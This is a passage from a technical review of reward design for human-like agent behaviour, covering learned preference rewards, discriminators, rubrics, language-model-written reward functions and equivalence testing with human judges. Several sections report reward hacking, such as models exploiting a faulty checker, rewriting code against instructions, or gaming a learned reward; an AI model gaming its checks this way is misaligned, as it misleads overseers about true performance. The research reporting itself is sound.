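The penalties lowered average success by 26 percentage points, almost entirely because of the two cap tasks. On the other two tasks, the penalties did about as well as the learned reward. The penalised hands also looked unnatural to the researchers, with fingers that stayed almost straight while turning the bottle cap and twisted or stretched oddly in the other tasks. But the team tried only one set of penalty weights, so gentler penalties might have worked better.

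The evidence that policies trained with the learned reward looked better comes from comparing them with the original policies. Over 17 tasks, people preferred the policies with the learned reward in 35.7% of trials and the original ones in 13.4%, and were unsure in the rest. After only one round, the figures had been 25.1% and 22.2%. The judges were the same five people whose choices had trained the reward model, so the result shows that the policies came to match those people's preferences. The success rate over the 17 tasks fell from 55% to 47%. Nobody compared the learned reward with the penalties in a blind test of human-likeness.

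### Restricting an agent to human movements

The simplest use of demonstrations is *behavioural cloning*, in which a network learns to predict what a person would do in each state. In tests by Guo and colleagues, cloned policies completed only 11% of attempts on average. Their own method, Macro Action Quantization (MAQ), takes short movements from people and lets reinforcement learning decide when to use them:

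1. A program cuts the demonstrations into overlapping pieces, usually of nine actions, and stores each with the state in which it began.
2. An encoder network compresses each piece into a list of numbers. The program replaces this list with the nearest entry in a *codebook*, which typically has 16 entries.
3. A decoder network rebuilds the nine actions from the codebook entry and the starting state. One entry can therefore produce slightly different movements in different situations.
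4. During reinforcement learning, the policy picks a codebook entry, the hand performs all nine actions, and the policy picks again.

The encoder, codebook and decoder learn together by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \|m - \tilde m\|^2 + \|\text{sg}[e] - e_k\|^2 + \beta\,\|e - \text{sg}[e_k]\|^2$$

where $m$ is the human movement, $\tilde m$ the rebuilt one, $e$ the encoder's output and $e_k$ the nearest codebook entry. The first term makes the rebuilt movement accurate. The others pull the codebook entry and the encoder's output towards each other, and $\text{sg}$ marks the quantity that each term leaves fixed.

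The reward contains no behaviour term. The agent maximises its task reward, but it can use only the movements available to it, a restriction similar to AlphaStar's limit on actions.

Guo and colleagues tested MAQ on a simulated hand that had to open a door, hammer a nail, twirl a pen and move a ball. They used 22 demonstrations per task for training and combined MAQ with three learning algorithms, IQL, SAC and RLPD. Without MAQ, IQL and RLPD still learn from the demonstrations, whereas SAC learns only from its own attempts. Nineteen people watched pairs of clips and chose the more human-like one. An agent's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it won. A similarity of 1 means the agent's movements were as close to the human movements as the human movements were to each other, and 0 means they were no closer than random movements.

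| Agent | Similarity to people | Success | Win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *People* | *1* | *100%* | *74%* |
| RLPD with MAQ | 0.56 | 52% | 71% |
| SAC with MAQ | 0.56 | 28% | 61% |
| IQL with MAQ | 0.63 | 39% | 61% |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.16 | 11% | 43% |
| RLPD | 0.10 | 68% | 38% |
| IQL | 0.21 | 14% | 38% |
| SAC | −0.49 | 19% | 14% |

The best agent was less human-like than the gap between 71% and 74% suggests. In a separate test that always paired an agent with a person, judges took RLPD with MAQ for the human 39% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. Some of the low scores also reflect failure at the task, as when one judge complained simply that an agent threw the hammer.

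Plain RLPD succeeded more often than any other agent but won only 38% of its comparisons. On the door task, it succeeded 96% of the time, versus 93% for RLPD with MAQ, but it pressed the handle with the back of its hand and pulled without gripping it. A designer would have needed to see this behaviour before writing a penalty for it.

Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues (May 2026) added a second, finer codebook in *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization*. When used with RLPD, their version, HiMAQ, matches each movement to one of 64 detailed entries, then matches that entry to one of 16 broader ones. The policy chooses among the 64, but the decoder still receives one of the 16. The finer level helps place those 16 to cover the human movements more closely.

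With RLPD, success rose from 52% to 61%, still below the 68% of plain RLPD. With IQL, it rose from 39% to 68%, mostly because the agent learned to hammer. In a new ranking by 22 judges, people won 71% of comparisons, HiMAQ with RLPD 54% and MAQ with RLPD 48%. MAQ had won 71% in the earlier ranking, but the two figures aren't comparable because the new ranking left out the plain agents, which were easy to beat. The clips came from each agent's five best runs out of 25, so the ranking may overrate agents that are often clumsy.

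### A discriminator as the source of reward

Demonstrations can also supply a reward. A *discriminator* is a network that estimates the probability that a sample of behaviour came from a person rather than the agent, and the agent's reward rises with this probability. The discriminator and agent train together, so the discriminator keeps learning from the agent's latest attempts. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon developed this form of imitation in 2016.

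For a behaviour $z$, the ideal discriminator outputs

$$D(z) = \frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(z) + \pi(z)}$$

where $\rho(z)$ is how often people show the behaviour and $\pi(z)$ how often the agent does. Suppose rapid camera reversals appear in 2% of the officers' clips and 38% of the agent's. A clip with reversals then scores 0.02/0.40, or 0.05. Once the agent's rate has fallen to 2%, such a clip scores 0.5, the same as anything else the agent does as often as people. The pressure stops at the human rate, whereas an ordinary penalty would keep pushing towards zero.

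Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, applied the idea to language models' writing. A model that earns reward only for passing tests may fix a bug by rewriting the whole program, which is of little use to the programmer. Their method, VARL, multiplies correctness by the discriminator's output:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \times D(\phi(y))$$

The first factor is 1 for a correct response $y$ and 0 otherwise. The function $\phi$ selects what the discriminator receives, such as the corrected code without the model's reasoning, or a short description of a story. Without this selection, the discriminator might distinguish human responses from the model's by length or formatting, and the model would learn to imitate those features. The designer therefore still has to decide which features matter.

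The team trained a model with seven billion parameters on 22,000 human bug fixes. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and its edits were about as small as those people made. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning reached similar accuracy but rewrote code from scratch, even though it was instructed not to. Training with the discriminator's reward alone produced small edits but did not improve accuracy.

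The share of stories that a language-model judge preferred to human-written ones rose from 2% to 22%. In a number puzzle with a deliberately faulty checker, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, while ordinary training led the model to exploit the fault. The discriminator could presumably spot this exploit easily because human solutions didn't contain it.

Damani and colleagues are only partly right that multiplying the two factors puts correctness first and removes the need for a weight. A wrong answer never earns a reward, but a less accurate model can earn more on average. A model that is right 90% of the time with an average discriminator score of 0.1 earns 0.09, while one that is right 20% of the time with a score of 0.5 earns 0.10. The designer may still need to set a minimum accuracy.

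### Expert checklists for language models

No program can check whether a piece of medical advice is good, and there may be many good answers. Experts can instead write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for judging the response to a particular question. A second language model, the judge, decides which criteria the response meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn these decisions into a reward:

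$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

$c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. The weights were 1.0 for essential points, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. With one criterion of each kind, a response that misses only the important point earns 2.2/2.9, or about 0.76.

Language models wrote most of the rubrics in the study. One experiment used rubrics written by doctors, from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and tested the trained models on 1,000 other conversations. Here the judge gave one overall rating based on the whole rubric instead of using the weighted sum.

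| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---:|
| Only the question and response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric by doctors | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Expert knowledge helped, but experts did not have to write the rubrics themselves. Given a good reference answer, a model could write a rubric that worked about as well as the doctors' own. A single generic checklist did worse than question-specific rubrics in the study's main tests because it missed what each question required.

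Gunjal and colleagues found that adding up points with fixed weights could be brittle. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a statistical model of the kind used to analyse exams. The model estimates a response's overall quality from the pattern of criteria it meets. On hard criteria in medicine and science, this method scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher than standard training.

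Models may also learn the easy criteria first. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training on about 320 prompts with about seven expert-curated criteria each. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then declined. Criteria about style, phrasing and format improved most, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet.

### What learned behaviour costs

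The amount of data needed depends heavily on the method and the behaviour. Microsoft Research needed only 50 comparisons to teach its navigation agent to keep away from walls, although that is a simple style and the researchers acted as the designer. Comparing two videos of a hand took 10 to 20 seconds and no special skill. Recording demonstrations for a robot hand usually takes special equipment and someone who can use it.

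The demonstrators can also limit how well the agent performs. In the hammering task, people took 451 steps on average, but the benchmark stopped each attempt after 200. Plain RLPD drove the nail in with one hard blow and always succeeded. With MAQ, it used several lighter blows, as people do, and succeeded 56% of the time. With a limit of 450 steps, this rose to 72%. Poor demonstrations do more harm. When Guo and colleagues used only the lowest-scoring quarter of the door demonstrations, success fell from 93% to 3%. With a random quarter, it fell only to 48%.

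Comparisons avoid this limit, since people can recognise a good backflip without being able to do one. But people can only choose among the runs they see. Ding and colleagues dropped a cup-swinging task partly because none of their policies moved in a human-like way, so the judges had no human-like run to choose.

An agent can exploit a learned reward just as it can exploit a hand-crafted one. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. At one stage, Microsoft's agent ignored its goal and moved to the point farthest from the walls. Checklists have the same weakness, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes as overfitting to brittle rubrics. *Verifier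 Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows how the average reward from an imperfect automatic checker can rise while true performance falls. It proposes auditing some responses and using the results to correct training.

A reward model also has no readable formula. With a written penalty, a designer can calculate how much success the agent will sacrifice to avoid a camera reversal, and can change one number if the officers change their minds. With a reward model, the designer has to infer the trade-off from test runs and collect new comparisons to change it. The designer can still rank known runs, as in the previous section, because that requires only the reward's output. Rubrics are readable, but the judge's decisions may not match what the rubric writers meant.

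### Combining written and learned terms

These costs suggest using learned terms only for what the designer cannot write down, in roughly this order:

1. **Write the task terms and firm limits by hand.** This includes anything people can't see in a video. Christiano and colleagues removed the torque penalties from their robot tasks because viewers could not judge torque, but a designer who wants to protect a motor has to keep them.
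2. **Try a few written behaviour terms.** If the officers keep making the same two or three complaints about the searching agent, written terms are probably enough. If every revision brings a new complaint, or they can only say that it looks wrong, it is time to collect data.
3. **Choose the data that people can supply.** Demonstrations suit tasks that people do well, at an acceptable speed and with the agent's controls. Comparisons suit movements that people can recognise but not perform, provided some of the agent's runs already look acceptable. Rubrics suit written answers whose requirements change from one question to the next.
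4. **Add the learned term to a policy that already works, and set a floor on performance.** Ding and colleagues found that training on the preference reward without the task reward ruined task performance, even with a penalty for straying from the original policy.
5. **Keep collecting judgements as the agent changes.** Some should come from people who supplied none of the training data.

For the fourth step, Microsoft Research adjusts the weight on the learned style automatically:

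$$w = w_{\max}\,\frac{J - V}{J_0 - V}$$

$J_0$ is the task score before the designer adds the style, $J$ is the current score and $V$ is the lowest acceptable score. In one test, $J_0$ was 150. If $V$ is 110, the style has its full weight when $J$ is 150, half its weight at 130 and none at 110. When $V$ was 150, the agent had no room to change and stayed close to the walls.

Microsoft also converted the style reward into potential-based shaping, which made training more successful. But such shaping doesn't change the best policy, so the agent could lose the style with longer training.

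## Letting language models write and revise the reward

A learned reward saves the designer from writing a formula for the wanted behaviour, but it leaves no formula to read or correct. A language model can also save this work by turning a plain-language description of the task into a reward function, written as a short program that the designer can read and change.

### Write, train, judge, revise

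Eureka, a system from 2023, set the pattern for most later work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes its loop:

1. A language model receives the task description and the simulator's source code, and writes a batch of reward functions.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a separate policy on each one.
3. A program scores every policy on the task and keeps the reward function whose policy did best.
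4. The language model receives that reward function, with a record of how each term's value changed during training, and writes a new batch of revised versions.

In one run, a robot arm had to press a button. The first eight reward functions all passed the checks for coding errors, but the policies trained on them had success rates from 0% to 89%. The same model wrote all eight from the same instructions, so the quality of a single draft is unpredictable, and training on several is a large part of the method.

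With a budget of 16 reward functions, Eureka did about the same on seven of ten robot-arm tasks whether it wrote all 16 at once or spread them over several rounds of revision. On the other three tasks, writing all 16 at once gave the worst results.

### Choosing the winner

The third step determines which behaviour is kept, and Eureka chooses by the benchmark's own score, such as the success rate. If that score depends only on where a package ends up, a robot that throws the package onto its target scores as well as one that pushes it there.

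REvolve, a later method aimed at tasks such as driving, relies on human judgment instead. People compare videos of two policies at a time, and REvolve converts their choices into Elo ratings, like those used to rank chess players. It also gives their written criticisms to the language model. REvolve keeps a population of reward functions instead of only the best one, because a lower-rated function may contain a useful idea.

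A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can also judge the trained policies. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, had GPT-5 split each instruction into subtasks, write the rewards and then inspect the trained policies. For each run, GPT-5 received up to 20 images and the values of the reward terms, and scored each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, with reasons. The method selected the reward function with the highest average score and used the reasons to guide the next revision.

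One instruction told a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. Eureka's reward produced a robot that threw the package. An early policy from the Reward Design Agent leaned on the package with its torso. GPT-5 gave the subtask of placing both hands on the package a score of 0.5, noting that the hands barely touched it. It then rewrote the subtask to require continuous contact with both hands, and changed the reward for moving the package to

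$$r_{\text{forward}} = f \times \min(c_{\text{left}},\, c_{\text{right}})$$

where $f$ is the original reward for forward movement, and each $c$ measures from 0 to 1 how well a hand is placed. A robot with one hand at 0.9 and the other at 0.1 now receives a tenth of the reward. Had the formula used the average of the two hands, it would still have received half.

The package soon reached its target in every test. The alignment score, which rates how closely a video follows the instruction, rose from only 0.30 to 0.68 over five rounds, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. Across four humanoid tasks, the Reward Design Agent averaged 0.70 for alignment and Eureka averaged 0.47, although Eureka succeeded slightly more often. On 12 tabletop tasks, the alignment scores were much closer, at 0.95 for the Reward Design Agent and 0.87 for Eureka. Many of those instructions describe little beyond the goal,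 so a policy had fewer other requirements to violate.

Another language model, GPT-4.1, gave the alignment scores, and Lee and colleagues report no human ratings. The method also requires a lot of computing, 240 to 360 GPU hours for each humanoid task.

A judge that sees only 20 still images can miss fast movement. If the twitching key-searcher takes 80 steps, the judge sees every fourth frame. The camera swings aside on odd steps and back on even ones, so all 20 frames show it pointing straight ahead. The judge could detect the twitch only from the reward's numbers, and only if the reward already had a term for camera movement.

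### Racing from a one-sentence instruction

The Gran Turismo experiment by Ma and colleagues tested how much of the expert work behind GT Sophy a language model could replace. They gave GPT-4o a deliberately vague task description: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They also gave it the names and descriptions of the game's variables, but no source code.

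In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions. A filter based on the trajectory alignment coefficient kept five of them, and the system trained an agent on each. GPT-4.1 then compared every pair of agents, using game data and video, to select a winner. One of the researchers watched the winner and wrote a comment for the next round. After the last round, the system trained a new agent on the winning reward for five times as long.

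The evaluation used one car and one track. Each agent started last behind 19 of the game's built-in drivers and raced for four laps. To set limits for sportsmanship, the team trained five agents with GT Sophy's current reward and used the longest time any of them spent touching other cars and the longest time any spent off course. An agent that exceeded either limit counted as finishing last. The team ran the whole process ten times for each of three versions.

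| Version | Agents within both limits | Better average finish than GT Sophy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ten rewards per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ten rewards per round, model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The difference between ten and eight could easily be chance, but the drop to three is too large for that. GPT-4.1 chose the winners in both versions with ten rewards, so the drop in reliable conduct came from replacing one person's comments, a few sentences per round, with a language model's. The limits are a rough measure of sportsmanship, because time in contact with another car doesn't show who caused the collision.

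The team compared GPT-4.1's choices with those of the ten human judges mentioned earlier. The model agreed with the judges 74% of the time, close to the 79% at which they agreed with one another. Its agreement fell to 71% with game data alone and 63% with video alone. The human judges had only the video. GPT-4.1 was therefore good mainly at judging what the game records as numbers, which makes it poorly suited to judging behaviour that merely looks wrong.

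GPT-4o contributed some knowledge of good behaviour. Of the 200 reward functions it wrote in the main version, 91% penalised jerky or unnatural driving, which the task description never mentions, although the researcher's comments may have mentioned it. All 200 penalised collisions and leaving the track. The system also produced agents that raced in reverse or drifted as much as possible, each from one sentence and a single run.

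The reward functions differed mainly in their weights. After the researchers adjusted the weights, almost any function could closely match the scores given by the best one. But when the researchers retrained two weak agents with the adjusted weights, only one improved in every respect. The other finished higher in its races but collided more.

### A language model and an expert tune the same weights

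If choosing the weights is the hard part, a language model might do it as well as a person. *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (Afonso, Leite and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's o3 model with one human expert on a simple racing game. The goal was to complete laps as fast as possible without leaving the track. Both could change the weights of the same four reward terms, which covered speed, leaving the track, position across the road and pointing along the track. After each round, both saw the same written summary of results but no video.

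| Round | Success, language model | Success, expert | Expert's off-track penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First guess | 12.4% | 0.0% | 1 |
| 1 | 73.6% | 13.6% | 1 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 66.0% | 10 |
| 3 | 72.4% | 86.8% | 20 |
| 4 | 76.8% | 93.6% | 50 |
| 5 | 80.4% | 26.0% | 100 |

The language model found decent reward weights after one round of feedback, but the expert eventually found better ones. Their best agents were almost equally fast, with the language model's taking 855 steps per lap and the expert's 850. The expert's final change only doubled the off-track penalty, but the success rate fell sharply and the car ran out of time in 52% of attempts, apparently because it had become too cautious near the edge of the track.

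In practice, the expert would have gone back to the weights from the fourth round, so the fair comparison is 93.6% against 80.4%. Even this comparison is uncertain, because it involves only one expert and one game. Results in the expert's last round had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points across the five random seeds, so some of the collapse may have been bad luck. Afonso and colleagues did not measure whether either car drove naturally, and neither the expert nor the model could have noticed unnatural driving, because they saw only written summaries.

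### Six methods on the same benchmark

These systems used different tasks, models and training budgets, so their results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs the methods under the same conditions. It compares Eureka, REvolve and the Reward Design Agent with three others. RF-Agent searches a branching tree of earlier reward functions, and R\* combines terms from different ones. CARD writes one reward function per round and skips training if that function ranks failed runs above successful ones.

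The 21 tasks came from four collections: ten for a robot arm, five for simple simulated bodies, four in which a robot cares for a person, and two in which a humanoid walks or crawls. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward function. Each search trained 40 policies, except with CARD, which trained four. CARD ran only on the first two collections.

REvolve did best overall, falling behind only the Reward Design Agent on the humanoid tasks. No other method consistently beat the rest. BIRD ran REvolve with the benchmark's reference reward in place of people's preferences, so its results aren't evidence for human feedback.

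The researchers next switched 30 individual design choices on and off. Only four clearly raised the benchmark score:

- judging each policy at the point in training when it earned the most under its own reward, instead of at the end;
- giving the language model a summary of the results;
- using task success to score the candidates;
- letting the language model see the last four turns of its own work.

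More elaborate ideas, such as maintaining separate populations or adding tips on reward design to the instructions, showed no clear benefit. Feedback on each reward term, one of Eureka's main features, showed no clear benefit either. The study covered nine tasks with five runs of each, so it could have missed small gains.

A combination of simple choices worked better than any published method. Starting from the Reward Design Agent, the researchers tried 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks and arrived at a version called ERA-U, which uses a vision model to pick the winner. ERA-S is identical except that it uses the reference reward instead. Over all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second, and they stayed first and second without the development tasks.

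### How the policies looked to people

The design-choice tests measured only the benchmark's score. To check whether that score reflected what people wanted, two of the researchers rated 257 clips without knowing which method had produced them. They used five-point scales to rate *completion* (whether the robot did the task) and *naturalness* (whether it did so in the way they expected). The table shows how closely their ratings followed the benchmark's score, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in ranking and 0 is no relation.

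| Tasks | Completion and score | Naturalness and score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Robot arm | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Simple bodies | 0.57 | Not rated |
| Care robot | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Humanoid | 0.26 | Almost all ratings at the minimum |

The two raters agreed less on naturalness (0.54) than on completion (0.83). They had also helped to design the study, and only 17 clips received naturalness ratings from both, so small differences in naturalness mean little. The first section's finding that all nine high-scoring humanoid policies looked unnatural is more reliable, because the raters were highly confident in every naturalness rating they gave the humanoids. They were highly confident in only 60% of their naturalness ratings for the robot arm and 47% of those for the care robot.

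One care robot had to scratch a simulated patient's itch. It too scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. It scored poorly on a separate reward that the benchmark's makers had written to represent patients' preferences. Force is hard to see in a video, so a human or vision-model judge could easily have approved this policy. A designer has to measure such forces and set a hard limit on them.

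The vision model's completion ratings were also least reliable for high-scoring policies. They differed from the benchmark's score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly twice the error of the human raters. A search that relies on such ratings therefore gets less accurate feedback as its policies improve.

### Does a stronger search widen the gap?

The BIRD researchers hypothesise that stronger automated search will widen the gap between score and naturalness unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. Their data support this for only some tasks.

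The humanoid tasks fit the prediction. Their reference reward can be high for a robot that hops backwards, so a better search can keep raising the score while naturalness stays very low. But the weak humanoid policies looked just as unnatural as the strong ones, so the search did not make the movement less natural. On the robot-arm tasks, policies with higher scores usually looked more natural, since there are few unnatural ways to do something like put a peg into a hole. Across all the collections, people rated 75 clips high for completion, and only 11 of those received very low ratings for naturalness.

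None of these studies compared a weak search with a strong one. A direct test would run the same search with, say, 10, 40 and 160 trained policies, once with only the score as feedback and once with naturalness included, and have people rate the winning policies.

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that feedback on behaviour helps. Its search keeps a record of every reward function it has tried, with a vision model's description of the resulting movement, and uses this record to decide which earlier attempt to revise. On three unusual gaits, such as crawling sideways like a crab, a panel of vision models gave the full system an average of 3.98 out of 5 for matching the request. Removing the record lowered the average to 2.80, and removing the video feedback as well lowered it to 1.84. The record makes the search stronger, and in this case the stronger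 search produced behaviour closer to the request.

ROOT's policies did less well when people judged them than when vision models did. Leaving out ties, people preferred them to those of five other methods in 51% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the gait.

The vision models' ratings could also be badly wrong. They gave a four-legged robot trained by one of the other methods 3.94 out of 5 for its trot, while the simulator's measure of the same gait was 0%. That measure multiplies scores for staying upright, speed, leg coordination and smoothness, so a zero on any one of them makes the whole measure zero. Even so, a search that selected policies by the vision models' ratings could have kept this one.

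Adding naturalness to the objective is therefore not enough if only models evaluate it. The Gran Turismo system's instruction included good sportsmanship from the start, and a vision model selected for it, but without a person's comments, seven of ten agents still broke the limits. The prediction is probably right for tasks like humanoid walking, where the score doesn't specify how to move, and the remedy depends on whether people or models supply the feedback.

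For the room search, a designer could let a language model draft and revise the reward, giving it the video of each run and the counts of camera reversals and furniture contacts. A separate rule outside the reward would still prohibit collisions with people, so revising the reward could not make them acceptable. The officers would watch only the winner of each round and say what is wrong with it. This takes a few minutes, and the Gran Turismo evidence suggests it is the step where a model is the worst substitute for people.

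## Testing whether people accept the behaviour

People's judgements depend on the versions they have already seen, so judging the finished policy requires new judges, new runs and a standard that the designer sets before seeing the answers. One agent learned to navigate a video game with a reward revised in response to observed faults, and nearly a hundred people then judged its behaviour.

### From three faults to a revised reward

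In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) removed everything except navigation from a commercial combat game. The character starts on an island, jumps to the main map and runs to a goal in one of 16 places.

Two agents from an earlier study served as baselines. The symbolic agent received only numbers describing its situation, while the hybrid agent also received an image. Both had learned from a reward with no behaviour terms. The team watched recordings of them, picked out three faults, and trained a new version of the hybrid agent with a penalty for each.

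| Event | Reward | Purpose, or fault it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline reward** | | |
| Each step | −0.01 | Reaching the goal quickly |
| Dying, for example by falling off the map | −1 | Staying alive |
| Getting closer to the goal | Small positive amounts | Guidance |
| Reaching the goal | +1 | Success |
| **Added penalties** | | |
| Camera angle changes by more than a threshold of 0.15 | Penalty | Wild camera swings and sudden turns |
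| Hitting a wall | −0.05 | Frequent collisions |
| Moving less than 220 map units in a step | −0.01 | Moving more slowly than expected |

The team chose these values to fit the scale of the original reward and experts' views of how much each fault mattered. A collision lowers the reward by as much as five extra steps do, so the agent still gets a higher reward by hitting a wall if that saves six steps.

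The team also changed the controls. The baselines could turn left or right by 30, 45 or 90 degrees. The new agent could turn by 18, 36, 45, 54, 72 or 90 degrees, which raised its number of possible actions from eight to 14.

After training, all three agents took about 60 steps, or 12 seconds, to reach the goal, so judges could not identify the baselines by a lack of skill.

### The verdict

The judges were American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each watched six pairs of videos in random order, with one video of a person and one of an agent side by side, and never learned which was which. For each pair, the judge chose the one that navigated "more like a human would in the real world", then gave a reason and said how certain they were.

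Milani and colleagues counted an agent as passing if the 95% confidence interval for the judges' median accuracy included 0.5, the accuracy expected from guessing. The interval is the range of medians that fit the data reasonably well.

| Agent | Judges | Median accuracy | Middle half of judges | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Symbolic | 50 | 0.83 | 0.67–1.00 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Hybrid | 50 | 0.83 | 0.67–1.00 | 0.83–1.00 |
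| Revised | 92 | 0.50 | 0.33–0.67 | 0.50–0.50 |

A typical judge picked the person in five of six pairs against either baseline, but in only three of six against the revised agent. More people had judged the revised agent, so the team repeated its analysis with random groups of 50 judges. The agent passed every time, with an average interval of 0.44 to 0.63.

### The reasons judges gave

Two researchers sorted 395 of the written reasons into categories. Judges most often mentioned how smooth the movement was, responses to the surroundings and an apparent sense of purpose. Smoothness accounted for about 40% of the labels for behaviour that judges found human-like and 49% of the labels for behaviour they did not find human-like, which supports the team's decision to address the camera swings.

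But judges disagreed about how to interpret smooth movement. Those who correctly identified the person more than 80% of the time tended to see it as human, while less accurate judges more often saw it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected an AI to move perfectly.

Average accuracy alone could have produced a false pass. If half the judges always chose the smoother video and the other half always rejected it, average accuracy would be 50% even though everyone could tell the videos apart. The spread of scores makes this unlikely. Two opposed groups would have produced many scores near zero and six, but the middle half of the judges got between two and four pairs right, as random guessing would produce.

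The question the judges were asked was ambiguous. Of the 53 answers Milani and colleagues checked, 11 were clearly about how people play video games, 2 were about how people move in real life, and 40 could have meant either. One judge treated bumping into a wall as a sign of a human player, because players get distracted. A judge thinking of how people really walk would probably have drawn the opposite conclusion.

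Judges' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were as uncertain about the symbolic agent, which they usually detected, as about the revised agent, which they usually failed to detect. They may have been uncertain about the symbolic agent because its videos were shorter, averaging 8.3 seconds compared with 15.3 for the hybrid agent's.

### What the pass leaves open

The revised agent had both new penalties and new controls, so the experiment can't separate their effects. An agent whose smallest turn is 30 degrees may look jerky under any reward. Testing two more agents would separate the effects, one with the old reward and the new turning angles, and one with the new reward and the old angles. If the agent with the old reward also passed, the penalties might have been unnecessary.

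The median is also a coarse measure when each judge sees only six pairs. If every judge had a 57% chance of picking the person in each pair, about 52% of judges would still get three or fewer right, so the median would probably remain 0.50. The interval of 0.50 to 0.50 has no width because the scores are so coarse, so it doesn't show that the judges' true accuracy was exactly 50%.

A deeper problem is that an agent passes when the study fails to find a difference. Small studies find fewer differences than large ones, so a designer could help a poor agent pass by recruiting fewer judges. *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (2026), which compares AI judges with human raters, states more generally that failing to detect a difference does not establish equivalence.

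### What an equivalence test requires

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the agent. The designer first sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. Suppose the judges may pick the person between 40% and 60% of the time. The agent passes only if the data rule out both a rate above 60% and a rate below 40%. In practice, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. If judges get exactly half of $n$ independent answers right, the interval is approximately

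$$0.5 \pm 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

If the answers split evenly, the confidence interval runs from 38% to 62% with 50 answers, and the agent fails, but it narrows to 42% to 58% with 100 answers, and the agent passes. Results rarely split exactly in half, so a designer needs more than 100 answers to be reasonably sure of passing a good agent. The table gives the number needed for an 80% chance of passing one.

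| Judges' true accuracy | Margin of 40–60% | Margin of 45–55% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | about 215 | about 860 |
| 53% | about 315 | about 3,850 |

The revised navigation agent received 92 × 6 = 552 answers, which looks like plenty. But they all concerned the same six pairs of videos. If the person happens to be easy to spot in one pair, 92 judges will mostly report the same fact 92 times. A standard correction gives the number of independent answers that carry the same information:

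$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of answers per pair, and $\rho$ measures how alike the answers to one pair are. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.1, so that accuracy typically varies by about 16 percentage points from pair to pair. The 552 answers would then give about as much information as 55 independent ones. If half of them were right, the interval would run from 39% to 61%, extending slightly beyond the wider margin.

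If the same 552 answers were spread over 60 pairs, they would count as about 300 independent answers, and the interval would shrink to roughly 45% to 55%. Once a test has a reasonable number of judges, recording more runs can help far more than recruiting more judges.

*BEAGLE* (2026) ran an equivalence test on simulated students, asking 71 people whether records of students' work were real or AI-generated. Of the 852 answers, 52.8% were right. The difference from guessing just missed statistical significance, which on its own proves little. Participants also tended to answer "real", doing so for 62% of the real records and 57% of the simulated ones.

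The researchers therefore used $d'$, which measures how well judges tell two things apart after allowing for such a leaning. They measured a $d'$ of 0.15, and the test placed it within 0.3 of zero. For a judge with no leaning, a $d'$ of 0.3 corresponds to about 56% accuracy. Whether that is close enough to guessing depends on the use, so the designer has to choose a margin rather than borrow a conventional one.

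*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) points out that nobody can test two agents in infinitely many contexts, and its definition of indistinguishable agents includes a tolerance. The paper also proves that, under its strictest definition, tolerances add up. If version three is within 5 points of version two, and version two is within 5 points of a person, version three may be 10 points from the person. Testers should therefore compare each new version with human recordings as well as with the previous version.

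### Distances from human recordings

Judging takes time, so researchers often calculate how closely an agent's movements match recordings of people. *Dynamic time warping* compares two sequences while allowing either to pause or run ahead. It fills in a grid of running totals:

$$D(i,j) = |x_i-y_j| + \min\{D(i-1,j),\;D(i,j-1),\;D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

Here $x_i$ is the agent's $i$th value and $y_j$ is the person's $j$th. Each entry is the gap between two values plus the smallest total among its neighbours, and the last entry is the distance.

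Suppose a person's camera points at 0, 0, 20 and 40 degrees on successive steps, and the agent's at 0, 20, 40 and 40. Comparing them step by step gives a total difference of 40 degrees. Dynamic time warping gives zero, because the agent makes the same movement one step earlier.

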